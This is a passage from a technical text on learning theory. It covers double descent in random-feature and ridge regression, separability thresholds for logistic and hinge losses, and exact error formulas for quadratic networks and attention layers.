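The term E_ridge comes from the overlaps between samples, which determine the predictions of a minimum-norm fit. The overlap of samples i and k is the average, over all p units, of the product of their features. As p grows, the linear parts of the features contribute xᵢ·x_k/d to this average, and the noise parts contribute λ* when i = k and zero otherwise. The overlap matrix is therefore XXᵀ/d + λ*I, the matrix that ridge regression of strength λ* inverts. An infinitely wide student without a penalty makes the same predictions on new inputs as a linear student with ridge penalty λ*.

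This student still fits every training label exactly. Ridge regression leaves a residual on each sample, and the nonlinear parts of the features fit that residual. On a new input, the nonlinear parts are unrelated to those in training, so their contributions average out.

The implicit ridge λ* can be stronger than the optimal one. Linear ridge regression does best at λ = σ², and an explicit penalty can only add to λ*, so when σ² is below λ*, the best explicit penalty on an infinitely wide student is zero. Mei and Montanari proved that such a transition exists. Their expression for the critical signal-to-noise ratio contains n/d, but it simplifies to 1/λ*, or about 2.75 for the ReLU. (The formal proposition in their paper swaps the two cases, but the informal summary has them right.) At n = 4d and σ² = 0.1, the ReLU's ridge of 0.363 gives an error of 0.139, compared with 0.133 for least squares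 on the raw inputs and 0.132 for the best ridge. The random layer therefore does not help with a linear teacher at this noise level.

In the proportional limit, random features learn only the linear part of a nonlinear teacher, and the rest acts as label noise, as in plain linear regression. Mei and Montanari checked this with 300 samples of dimension 100. They compared a linear teacher with noise of variance 0.5 to two noiseless teachers whose quadratic parts had the same variance, and the three test errors were nearly equal. Learning the quadratic part would take on the order of d² features, where d is the input dimension.

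A different kind of error remains when n grows much faster than p and d. The student has all the data it could use, but too few features to fit the share B(p/d) of the teacher.

When p and n are both finite, the best explicit penalty removes the peak, as in linear regression. In Mei and Montanari's calculations, the test error of the student with this penalty falls steadily as p grows.

### A second peak at n = d

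The infinitely wide student amounts to linear ridge regression, so with a weak ridge it should also show a rounded peak near n = d. *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020) studies ridge regression on random features, with p and d fixed and n increasing. With strong label noise and a tanh activation, the error peaked near n = d and again at n = p, a pattern the paper calls triple descent. A three-layer network trained by gradient descent behaved similarly.

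The formula for infinite width shows when the first of these peaks is visible. (The peak at n = p is absent, since p is infinite.)

| n/d | tanh, σ² = 0.5 | ReLU, σ² = 5 | tanh, σ² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

At n = d, the student multiplies the label noise by about 2.4 for tanh and 1.44 for the ReLU. The ReLU is less linear, so its implicit ridge is stronger and its peak lower. With moderate noise, the falling signal error hides the peak, and the first column is only flat between n = 0.5d and n = d. d'Ascoli and colleagues likewise saw the peak at n = d only when the noise was stronger than the signal.

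They explain the two peaks by rank. The linear part of the features has rank at most d, which it reaches at n = d. Its smallest nonzero eigenvalues are tiny there, but the nonlinear part adds to them, so the full Hessian keeps a gap. The gap closes at n = p, where the nonlinear part reaches its own full rank. The length of the trained weights a also peaks at n = p, while the length of Fᵀa, the weights of the student's linear part, peaks at n = d.

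A stronger ridge, or averaging the predictions of ten students with different random first layers, largely removed the peak at n = p but hardly changed the one at n = d. A ridge of strength λ* already acts at n = d, so a small addition changes little. Averaging cannot remove that peak because it comes from label noise alone, and all ten students train on the same noisy labels. At n = p, the random choice of first layer also contributes. With a linear activation, λ* is zero, and if p > d the only peak is at n = d, since extra width adds no independent features.

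### Do two kinds of complexity share one axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues increased the parameter count first by adding leaves to a single decision tree and then, once the tree could not grow further, by averaging more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the two separately, the error was U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves and only fell with the number of trees. Double descent appeared where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move the peak by switching earlier.

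Curth and colleagues find that a random-feature model can grow in two ways, either by fitting more principal components of the features (the directions along which the training data vary) or by using more features to improve a fixed number of components. When the number of features p exceeds the number of samples n, the minimum-norm fit equals least squares on n principal components, so adding features improves those components without adding new ones to fit. On MNIST with 10,000 samples, they kept only k components and then added features. The peak in test error moved with k, and alternating between the two kinds of growth produced several peaks, even in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

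To compare such models on one scale, they count the effective number of parameters. Every prediction in this family is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the count is n times the average sum of squared weights. On training inputs, the count for ridgeless least squares is the smaller of n and p, the same as the degrees of freedom. On test inputs it behaves differently. Independent label noise contributes σ² times the sum of squared weights to the error, so the test-time count divided by n is the factor that multiplies σ² in the variance. For p < n this factor is (p/n)/(1 − p/n), which is the response V. With n = 4d, σ² = 0.1 and a ReLU, the formulas give:

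| p/n | Training count/n | Test-time count/n | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5.25 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The table supports part of the argument. The number of fitted directions stops growing at p = n, and the test-time count falls beyond that point, so a wider student is simpler in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, similarly holds that double descent is compatible with the bias-variance decomposition.

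However, the test-time count does not determine the error. A student with p = 0.2n and an infinitely wide one have almost the same count, but their errors are 0.78 and 0.14, because the narrow one fails to capture half of the teacher. This is consistent with the account of Curth and colleagues, whose plots show a separate U-shaped curve for each added set of features, with the curves shifting downwards as features are added. The usual trade-off holds along each curve but cannot predict how far apart the curves are.

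The choice of axis does not produce the divergence either, because the test-time count of effective parameters itself becomes infinite at p = n, where the fit has used all n degrees of freedom and the smallest eigenvalue reaches zero. Keeping only k < n components discards the smallest eigenvalues and leaves n − k degrees of freedom unused, so the peaks that Curth and colleagues create by switching axes before k reaches n can stay finite. The same divergence appears when n grows while the model stays fixed.

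Curth and colleagues' account also helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent for so long. In classical theory, they often measured error on the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. An interpolating student predicts the noisy training label at each input, so this error is 2σ² at every width beyond the threshold, with no second descent. Curth and colleagues limit their claims to models other than deep networks.

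## What changes with logistic and other losses?

With the square loss, the interpolation threshold is where the number of samples equals the number of weights. Most classifiers train on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yz)) for a label y = ±1 and a prediction z, which has a different threshold. The six equations give the threshold for any convex loss.

### The general threshold condition

Loureiro and colleagues write the effective curvature as V̂ = (α/V)(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]), where μ is the left-out prediction on a sample and z is the fitted one. Substituting this into V = 1/(λ + V̂) and rearranging gives

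α(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]) = 1 − λV.

If ∂z/∂μ = 1, the sample's own label has no marginal effect on its prediction, and if ∂z/∂μ = 0, the label completely determines it. The left side is therefore the number of degrees of freedom per weight, as in ridge regression.

As λ goes to zero, V either stays finite or diverges. If it stays finite, λV vanishes and

α(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]) = 1,

so the data determine every weight direction. If V grows like 1/λ, the data leave a fraction λV of the directions undetermined. The interpolation threshold is the lowest α at which the finite solution exists.

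For the square loss, 1 − ∂z/∂μ = V/(1 + V) on every sample, so the condition gives V = 1/(α − 1), which is positive only for α > 1. No convex loss can have a threshold below α = 1, because each sample uses at most one degree of freedom. The threshold can be higher if some samples do not constrain their predictions however large V becomes.

### When a plane separates the classes

The logistic loss falls towards zero as yz grows. A student can fit all its training labels if some weight vector w gives yᵢw·xᵢ > 0 for every sample, so that a plane through the origin separates the two classes. Scaling up such a w always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum without a penalty, and the weights grow without bound as λ goes to zero. The second derivative of the logistic loss is 0.2 at z = 1 but only 0.00005 at z = 10, so the curvature disappears and V diverges.

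In 1965, Cover calculated how many samples it takes to prevent linear separation when the labels are fair coin flips. For n inputs in general position in d dimensions, the probability that some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes equals the probability of fewer than d heads in n − 1 fair coin flips. This probability is exactly one half at n = 2d. With d = 1,000, it is 99 per cent for 1,900 samples and 1.5 per cent for 2,100.

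Informative labels are easier to separate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for Gaussian inputs and a logistic teacher. Let the teacher's output ν have variance one, let the label be +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γν)), and write a = yν. Then the threshold is at

d/n = min over t of E[(ξ − t·a)₊²],

where ξ is an independent standard Gaussian and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero.

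The formula compares the corrections needed to classify every sample correctly with those the student can make. Suppose the student has t units of weight along the teacher and one unit spread over the other directions, which carry no information about the labels. The uninformative weights add Gaussian noise ξ to each prediction, so a sample is misclassified when ξ > t·a. The corrections needed have a total squared length of n·E[(ξ − t·a)₊²]. By Gordon's comparison theorem, the student can make corrections with a squared length of up to d if its uninformative weights are chosen well. If this is enough for some t, a separating plane exists.

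For coin-flip labels, the expectation is smallest at t = 0, where it equals ½, which is Cover's result. For γ² = 5, numerical integration gives a minimum of about 0.326 near t = 0.88, so the classes stop being separable above about 3.1 samples per weight. Candès and Sur checked their curve on 50 datasets of 4,000 samples for each combination of parameters, and the observed boundary matched. Unbalanced labels also make separation easier. When 90 per cent of the labels are +1 and the inputs carry no information, the threshold for a student with an intercept is d/n = 0.255.

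The fitted weights are too large even when n is well above the threshold. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) derives three equations for the unpenalized fit, one of which is the threshold condition above in the form E[∂z/∂μ] = 1 − d/n. The equations have a solution only where the classes are not separable. With γ² = 5, the fitted weights are on average 1.17 times the teacher's at n = 10d and 1.50 times at n = 5d, and the factor grows without limit as n approaches 3.1d. A student with five samples per weight therefore assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 to many labels that are far from certain.

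### The error at the threshold

For a teacher whose label is the sign of ν, the probability of misclassifying a fresh input is

arccos(m/√(ρq))/π,

as Loureiro and colleagues state. The argument of the arccosine is the cosine of the angle between the student's and the teacher's weights. Projected onto the plane of these two vectors, a Gaussian input points in a uniformly random direction, and the two disagree on a share of directions equal to the angle divided by π. The length of the weights drops out. If the teacher's label is the sign of ν + ε, with noise of variance σ², then ρ + σ² replaces ρ.

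With the square loss and no penalty, m stays finite at the threshold while q diverges, so the angle between the learned and true weights goes to 90 degrees and the classification error reaches ½. With the logistic loss, m and √q diverge at the same rate, and the angle stays below 90 degrees whenever the labels carry information.

The general condition even gives the error. Suppose α approaches the threshold from above. The weights become very long, and on their scale the logistic loss looks like max(0, −yz), which is flat on the correct side and a straight slope on the wrong side. V grows faster than the weights, so a sample whose left-out prediction has the wrong sign moves to a fitted prediction near zero and stays there, with ∂z/∂μ = 0. A sample whose left-out prediction is already correct hardly moves, with ∂z/∂μ = 1. Hence 1 − E[∂z/∂μ] is the share of left-out samples that the student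 gets wrong, which is the test error, and the condition becomes

test error at the threshold = 1/α = d/n.

Integration by parts in the formula of Candès and Sur gives the same result. For labels sign(ν + ε) with ρ = 1, the minimum gives a threshold of d/n = θ/π, where θ solves θ/tan θ = 1/(1 + σ²).

| Noise variance σ² | Samples per weight at the threshold | Test error at the threshold | Lowest possible error |
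|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.2 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.165 | 0.098 |
| 0.25 | 4.1 | 0.242 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.371 | 0.250 |
| Coin-flip labels | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without noise, the teacher separates the classes at any number of samples, so there is no separability threshold. The square loss still has its threshold at α = 1, because a linear prediction cannot equal the ±1 labels on more than d samples. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the separability transition to many other models of two-class labels and to inputs with elliptical instead of Gaussian distributions.

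The logistic test loss diverges at the threshold when labels are noisy, because the loss on a misclassified sample is proportional to the norm of the weights. Test accuracy therefore follows a different curve.

### The maximum-margin classifier

When many planes separate the classes, logistic regression with a vanishing ridge penalty selects the maximum-margin classifier, the plane whose nearest sample is as far away as possible. The weights grow as the penalty shrinks, and for long weights the nearest sample dominates the loss. For example, with weights of length 10, a direction that leaves two samples at distances 1 and 3 from the plane has a logistic loss of about 0.000045, while one that leaves both at 1.5 has a loss of about 0.0000006. Gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss converges to the same direction. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari,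 Ruan and colleagues, 2019) starts from this result.

They proved formulas for its margin and its error. Take a student of unit length with a share c of its length along the teacher, so that c is the cosine of the angle between them. For isotropic inputs, the margin is the largest κ for which some c between 0 and 1 satisfies

n·E[(κ − c·a − √(1 − c²)·ξ)₊²] ≤ d(1 − c²).

The c that achieves the maximum margin κ gives the test error, P(c·a + √(1 − c²)·ξ ≤ 0). With coin-flip labels and n = d, c is zero and the condition gives κ ≈ 0.47, so some plane keeps every sample at least 0.47 standard deviations away on its correct side. About 68 per cent of the samples lie exactly at that distance. These are the support vectors, and they alone determine the plane. The other samples have ∂z/∂μ = 1, so the data determine 0.68d weight directions, and λV tends to 0.32 as λ goes to zero.

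This student's error does not peak at the threshold as n varies. Montanari and colleagues found that, on the separable side, the error starts at ½ when n is much smaller than d and falls steadily as samples are added, right up to the threshold. Their formulas agreed with simulations at d = 800, averaged over 20 datasets. They attribute the difference from least squares partly to the fact that classification error is bounded, since an error that diverges at the threshold must fall on both sides of it.

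The margin predicts this error poorly. As n grows, the margin shrinks and the error falls, contrary to what classical theory suggests. The classical bound that Montanari and colleagues computed from the margin exceeds one at every ratio.

In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) studied how much a well-chosen ridge penalty λ helps when labels are noiseless, so that the classes are always separable. With the best λ, the logistic loss comes extremely close to the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest possible. The hinge loss and the maximum-margin classifier come somewhat less close, and ridge regression never comes close. For large α, the errors of the logistic loss, hinge loss and maximum-margin classifier decrease like 1/α, faster than the 1/√α rate given by margin-based bounds. The theory matched simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 20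 datasets.

### The logistic peak with random features

Classification error does peak when the model grows and the data stay fixed. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) applied the replica method to a student with p random features, each the sign of a random projection of the input. The teacher's labels were noiseless signs, with three samples per input coordinate (n = 3d). With λ = 0.0001, the error for the square loss peaked at p = n. For the logistic loss, it peaked at a smaller p, where the features first made the classes separable.

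The formula of Candès and Sur gives the position of this peak in the ridgeless limit. The share B(p/d) of the teacher's output that the features leave unexplained again acts as label noise. For the sign activation, λ* = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57. The peak is at p ≈ 0.37n, where B is 0.49, because there the noise that p features leave equals the noise that puts the threshold at p. The test error there is also 0.37, since at the threshold it equals p/n, the number of weights per sample.

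Least squares on the same features gives errors of 0.34 at p = 0.37n and 0.50 at p = n. This agrees with Gerace and colleagues, who report that the logistic loss beats the square loss everywhere except in a small region around the logistic loss's own peak. At very large p and with the best ridge, the two losses have similar errors, about 0.16 for logistic and 0.17 for square.

The peak's location depends on the amount of data. When n is much smaller than d, the features are nearly unrelated to the labels and the threshold is Cover's, p = n/2. As the number of samples per input coordinate grows, the peak moves to smaller values of p/n. Replacing the Gaussian projections with orthogonal ones, which capture more of the input, has the same effect. Gerace and colleagues compared the theory with simulations at d = 200 and d = 256, usually averaging over 30 random draws, and found very close agreement.

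Their calculation is not a proof, because it assumes that Gaussian features can replace the real ones. Mei and Montanari proved this for ridge regression, and Montanari and colleagues conjectured it for the maximum-margin classifier. Under this assumption, the error of the maximum-margin classifier falls steadily as the width grows past the threshold. At very large width, it equals the error of a soft-margin linear classifier on the raw inputs, which lets some samples violate the margin for a penalty. The nonlinear part of the features thus relaxes the fit, much as it acts as a ridge for the square loss.

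### Are typical separators as good?

The maximum-margin classifier is one of infinitely many planes that fit the training labels, so its low error could be a property of nearly all of them or a result of choosing the one with the largest margin. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied a separator drawn uniformly at random from all weight directions that classify every training sample correctly, for both a logistic teacher and a mixture of two Gaussian classes. For sufficiently small α, they proved that all but an exponentially small fraction of separators have nearly the same overlap with the teacher, and hence nearly the same test error.

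Training finds separators with lower error than that typical error. In experiments at d = 3,000 with 20 datasets per setting, gradient descent on the logistic loss clearly beat the typical separator at every α tried, up to α = 1. So did a convex program that maximises the average correlation with the labels while classifying every sample correctly. The Bayes-optimal estimator did better still.

Their equations give a large gap when data are scarce. For the logistic teacher with γ = 1 and one sample per hundred weights, a typical separator has, to first order in α, an overlap of 0.0033 with the teacher. The plain average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, also separates so few samples, and its overlap is 0.041, about twelve times as large. A typical separator has to put each training input on the correct side, but is otherwise so free that only about 8 per cent of its length lies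 along this informative average, and the rest points in arbitrary directions. The maximum-margin classifier has no such arbitrary part, because weight outside the span of the inputs would use up length without moving any sample away from the plane.

Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney had earlier concluded that good classifiers are abundant among the separators. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption that holds only if the distance between the two classes grows with d. In their own setting, the gap closes as α increases because each new sample removes some separators and the remaining ones lie closer to the teacher. The proof covers only small α, so the comparison at larger α relies on simulations and the numerical solution of the equations.

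### Corners and straight tails

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), consists of two straight lines and has no second derivative to supply curvature. Its curvature comes from the corner at yz = 1. For a sample with label +1, the proximal operator leaves μ unchanged if it is above 1, raises it by V if it is below 1 − V, and otherwise moves it exactly to 1. Only in the last case is ∂z/∂μ zero. The ridgeless condition above the threshold therefore reads

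α·P(1 − V < yμ < 1) = 1,

which means that d of the n samples sit exactly at the corner. This agrees with linear programming, where the minimum of a piecewise linear function of d weights generally lies at a point that d of its corners fix.

The hinge and logistic losses have the same separability threshold. On the separable side, they select the same maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero, but the weights differ in length. The hinge loss is zero once every sample has yz ≥ 1, so its weights stop growing at a finite length, which is inversely proportional to the margin and diverges only at the threshold.

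In regression, the Huber loss limits the influence of outliers. It equals the square loss for residuals up to a size δ and continues as a straight line beyond that. A sample in the straight part has ∂z/∂μ = 1 and contributes no curvature. The condition becomes

α·P(|y − μ| ≤ δ(1 + V))·V/(1 + V) = 1,

the square-loss condition with only a fraction of the samples counted.

Suppose α = 2, ρ = 1, and the noise has variance 0.1 on nine samples in ten and variance 10 on the tenth. With a Huber threshold of δ = 0.5, solving the equations numerically gives a response of V ≈ 1.31, with 88 per cent of the samples in the quadratic part of the loss. Least squares gives V = 1, so the Huber student has less curvature. But its squared weight error is about 0.26, compared with 1.09 for least squares, because the Huber loss limits the effect of outliers on the weights.

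This protection does not move the threshold. Any n ≤ d labels can still be fitted exactly, and as α falls to one, V grows faster than the typical left-out residual. The bound δ(1 + V) then exceeds nearly every residual, all samples count again, and the Huber student behaves like least squares, with the same diverging error. (A loss whose tails level off completely, to ignore outliers altogether, is not convex.)

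## Do the equations hold for networks that learn features?

Every student so far has had a single trained layer of weights, on fixed inputs or features, and a convex loss. Training a neural network's hidden layer as well makes the loss non-convex, so the convex proofs no longer apply directly. For one kind of network, a change of variables makes the problem convex again, and a pair of scalar equations then gives the error.

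Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, solved a network with one hidden layer of p units that square their inputs:

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_k [(w_k·x)² − |w_k|²]/d.

The subtracted term gives the output mean zero on Gaussian inputs. Training adjusts the vectors w_k, the rows of a p × d matrix W, to minimise Σ(y − f(x))² + λ|W|², where the second term is the usual weight decay. The teacher is a network of the same form with p* hidden units, and its labels include Gaussian noise of variance σ².

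### From weights to a positive matrix

The sum of the squares (w_k·x)² equals xᵀ(WᵀW)x. With S = WᵀW/√(pd), the network's output is therefore

f(x) = (xᵀSx − Tr S)/√d,

where the trace Tr S is the sum of the diagonal entries. The output is linear in S. In two dimensions, for example, hidden units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) compute (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂². Units with weights (√2, 0) and (0, √2) compute the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish the two networks. As a function of W the loss is non-convex, because W and −W fit equally well while their average, zero, fits nothing. As a function of S it is an ordinary square loss.

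The symmetric matrix S has no negative eigenvalues (it is "positive", for short) because xᵀSx is a sum of squares. When p ≥ d, every positive matrix corresponds to some W, so training the network amounts to choosing the best positive S. Erba and colleagues also rely on an earlier theorem that, when p ≥ d, every local minimum of the loss in W is global. So if gradient descent converges to a minimum, it has found the best S.

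In the new variables, weight decay becomes a penalty on the nuclear norm of S. The sum of all squared weights is √(pd)·Tr S, and the trace of a positive matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, which is its nuclear norm. An eigenvalue of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to this norm but only 0.0001 to a ridge penalty on the entries of S, which sums the squared eigenvalues. Weight decay therefore favors removing small eigenvalues, and the trained network uses few directions of the input space, much as the lasso uses few weights. The student's width p enters only through the product λ√(p/d), so a student ten times wider reaches the same error once λ is adjusted to keep that product fixed.

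A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, or about d²/2, and each label gives one linear equation in those entries. The relevant number of samples n is therefore of order d², so α = n/d² for these networks.

### Two equations for the matrix

The inputs to this regression are the products x_i x_j, which are not Gaussian. Erba and colleagues replace each sample's matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√d with a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix, and use universality theorems to show that the limiting errors stay the same. The problem then becomes a regression on Gaussian inputs with d²/2 weights and a penalty that acts on eigenvalues. They prove their result with a version of message passing whose weight update acts on the whole matrix at once.

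In ridge regression, each trained weight was a rescaled copy of the teacher's weight plus noise. Here the trained matrix has the same eigenvalues as the matrix obtained by taking S* + δZ, lowering every eigenvalue by t, and setting the negative ones to zero. S* is the teacher's matrix, and Z is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2 with a semicircular density. The penalty determines the shift t, and the finite amount of data determines the noise level δ.

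Random matrix theory gives the distribution of the eigenvalues x of S* + δZ from those of S* alone. Let J(δ, t) be the average of (x − t)₊² over this distribution, and let Q be the average squared eigenvalue of S*. The fitted prediction on a training sample is again z = (μ + Vy)/(1 + V). (Erba and colleagues work with a quarter of this V and write it Σ.) Their two fixed-point equations, rearranged, are

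4αV/(1 + V) = (1/δ) ∂J/∂δ,

4αδ² = σ² + 2(Q − J + t ∂J/∂t + δ ∂J/∂δ),

with t = λ√(p/d)·(1 + V)/(4α).

Both sides of the second equation equal the test error E, including the label noise. Erba and colleagues report half the squared error and leave out the label noise. On the right, the bracket is the squared distance between S and S*, divided by d. On the left, δ² = E/(4α), so the noise in the matrix is proportional to the error and inversely proportional to the number of samples.

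The first equation counts degrees of freedom in two ways, like the curvature equation of ridge regression. Multiplied by d²/4, its left side is nV/(1 + V), the number of degrees of freedom that the fit takes from the samples. The right side counts them in the matrix. Each free entry of S belongs to a pair of eigenvectors of S* + δZ, with eigenvalues x and y, and the pair counts as

[(x − t)₊ − (y − t)₊]/(x − y)

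degrees of freedom. It counts fully if both eigenvalues survive the cut, not at all if both fall below it, and partly if only one survives.

### A threshold below the parameter count

As before, the interpolation threshold is the point where V diverges as λ goes to zero. Above the threshold, V stays finite in this limit, so the shift t vanishes. At the threshold, the first equation becomes α = (∂J/∂δ)/(4δ) at t = 0, where δ is given by the second equation.

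When noise dominates the labels, δ is large and the teacher's matrix hardly matters. The eigenvalues of δZ are symmetric about zero, so a quarter of the pairs of eigenvalues are both positive and count as one, a quarter are both negative and count as zero, and the remaining half are mixed and count as one half on average. The student can therefore use half of the d²/2 free entries, and the threshold is n = d²/4. A positive matrix can thus fit only half as many random labels as an unrestricted symmetric one. In geometry, d²/4 is also known as the largest number of random points through which one can typically draw an ellipsoid centred at the origin.

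With very little noise, the threshold depends on the teacher. Let κ* = p*/d be the teacher's relative width, less than one. Pairs that involve at least one direction used by the teacher count fully, because a small change in such an entry does not push an eigenvalue below zero. Only the pairs within the unused directions, a fraction (1 − κ*)² of the total, count half. This gives the formula of Erba and colleagues,

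α = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4,

which rises to ½, the full parameter count, at κ* = 1 and stays there for wider teachers.

For d = 100, the matrix has 5,050 free entries. The student can fit about 2,500 random labels, but about 3,400 nearly noiseless labels from a teacher with 20 hidden units. Both numbers are the same whether the student has 100 hidden units (10,000 weights) or 1,000 (100,000 weights). The threshold here also depends on the teacher and the noise, as it did for the logistic loss, whereas in ridge regression it depended only on the numbers of samples and weights.

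Without label noise, a ridgeless student recovers the teacher before the interpolation threshold. Below the threshold, many positive matrices fit the labels, and weight decay selects the one with the smallest trace, which is often the teacher's when the teacher is narrow. For κ* = 0.2, the formulas of Erba and colleagues give perfect recovery at α ≈ 0.256 and an interpolation threshold of 0.34. The gap is far wider for narrower teachers. With d = 1,000 and 10 hidden units in the teacher, the student recovers the teacher from about 23,000 samples, while other positive matrices still fit the data until about 255,000. As κ* shrinks to zero, the number of samples needed for recovery approaches three per weight of the teacher.

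### A cusp in the test error

In the quadratic network, V diverges at the threshold but the test error stays finite, whereas in ridgeless regression on isotropic inputs with noisy labels, the test error diverges together with the finite part of V. We can show this with a simple teacher whose equations reduce to integrals over the semicircle. We take S* to be the identity matrix, as for d hidden units of equal strength in orthogonal directions. The teacher's output then has variance 2, and we set σ² = 0.2 to match the noise-to-signal ratio in the earlier tables. The last column gives the error of minimum-norm least squares on the same products x_i x_j, without the positivity constraint.

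| α = n/d² | V, ridgeless | Test error, quadratic network | Test error, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | infinite | 1.96 | 1.85 |
| 0.25 | infinite | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| 0.4 | infinite | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| 0.427 | infinite | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 0.45 | 37 | 1.76 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1.43 | infinite |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The network's threshold is at α ≈ 0.427, where the error has a sharp but finite peak. Most of the rise happens between α = 0.4 and the threshold, and the error falls more gradually after it. From α = 0.7 onwards, the noise is too weak to make any eigenvalue of S* + δZ negative, so the positivity constraint has no effect and the network and least squares agree exactly. With few samples, the network does worse than least squares because weight decay favours matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues, and the identity has no zero eigenvalues. With a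 narrow teacher, the network would do better than least squares.

The peak stays finite because the positivity constraint limits the feedback from the test error to the noise in the trained weights. In least squares all the noise remains, so a test error of E feeds back E/(2α), which equals E at α = ½, and the error diverges. In the network, the constraint removes part of the noise, and the fraction of its squared size that remains approaches one half as the noise grows. For large E the feedback is therefore about E/(4α), which is less than E whenever α exceeds ¼, and the threshold always lies above ¼ when the labels carry any signal. If the labels are pure noise, the threshold is exactly ¼, and the error, σ²·4α/(4α − 1), diverges there.

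Erba and colleagues compared their equations with trained networks for a teacher with κ* = 0.2. Without label noise, gradient descent at d = 300 followed the predicted curve closely, even where the test error was very small. With σ² = 0.5 and λ = 0.02, they also trained the network at d = 300 with a quasi-Newton method (L-BFGS) and ran a convex solver on the matrix problem at d = 50 and d = 100. All three agreed with the theory. Each point is an average over 16 random teachers and datasets. The predicted singular values of the trained weights also matched those measured in networks at d = 400.

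The result also holds for narrow students, with p < d, as long as the best positive matrix has at most p nonzero eigenvalues. If it has more, the limit on the number of hidden units changes the solution and makes the matrix problem non-convex.

### Attention layers

Attention is the part of a Transformer that determines how much each word, or "token", in a sequence draws on each of the others. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) applied the matrix approach to it in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*. Their input is a sequence of T tokens, each a vector of d standard Gaussians. The layer computes the products x_aᵀSx_b for all pairs of tokens, with S again proportional to the product of a trained weight matrix and its transpose. A softmax then turns each row of this T × T table into positive numbers that add up to one. Real attention layers use separate matrices for the two tokens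 in a product (the "query" and the "key"), but this model uses the same matrix for both.

Weight decay again becomes a nuclear-norm penalty on S, and six order parameters describe the trained layer. V is still the trace of the inverse Hessian of the loss, and the hatted variables again set how much noise the matrix contains and where the penalty cuts its eigenvalues. The proximal operator now acts on a T × T table of products instead of a single prediction.

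For a vanishing penalty, they obtain the interpolation threshold

α = (∂J/∂δ)/(2δ(T² + T − 2)),

evaluated at t = 0 with the same δ as for a quadratic network with the same teacher matrix and noise variance. The attention threshold is therefore the quadratic network's threshold divided by T(T + 1)/2 − 1. This divisor is the number of equations that each sample supplies. A symmetric T × T table has T(T + 1)/2 distinct entries, but adding one constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged, so one combination has no effect on the output. A sequence of two tokens supplies two equations and halves the threshold, while a sequence of ten supplies 54.

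Boncoraglio and colleagues trained the layer with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at d = 100 with two tokens per sequence. The training and test errors matched the theory, both for a square weight matrix and for one with 0.75d columns. A peak of "oddly asymmetric shape" appeared near the threshold when the penalty was weak and vanished when it was strong. This agreement matters more than for the quadratic network because the softmax makes the loss non-convex even as a function of S, and no theorem guarantees that Adam finds the global minimum. The paper presents its formulas as a claim with a proof sketch.

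The theory also explains why the factorised form of attention works well. Training S directly with a ridge penalty on its entries gives a more flexible layer, because S can then have negative eigenvalues. In experiments with a teacher of rank 0.05d, this layer had clearly higher test error than the factorised one at every sample size, even with the best penalty for each method. A factorised student can learn a teacher of very low rank p* from on the order of p*·d samples, while a student that trains S directly needs on the order of d².

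The eigenvalues of the trained matrix show which features the layer has learned. If the teacher's eigenvalues decay quickly, the trained matrix has a bulk of small eigenvalues that come from noise and a few larger ones that each correspond to a feature of the teacher. With more data, more features emerge from the bulk, strongest first. This part of the analysis assumes that the equations remain valid when n is not proportional to d². Simulations support this assumption, but no one has proved it yet.

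Real Transformers use many attention heads in parallel. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a layer with a fixed number of heads, each with a single trained vector of length d, so the relevant ratio is again n/d. The task is to find the one token in a sequence that carries a hidden signal made up of several features. The equations have the same form as the six for ridge-penalised students, except that m, q and V are now matrices with a row for each head.

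In this model the heads specialise at sharp thresholds in n/d. Below the first threshold, all heads behave alike. As data increase, they pick up the features one by one, from strongest to weakest. In one version of the task, the test error rises with more data because the heads fit chance patterns, and falls only after they pick up the first feature. A weak penalty can also make the heads differ from one another without learning any feature. Networks trained with L-BFGS from random starting weights reproduced the predicted errors at d between 2,000 and 6,000.

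### An optimal learner has no peak

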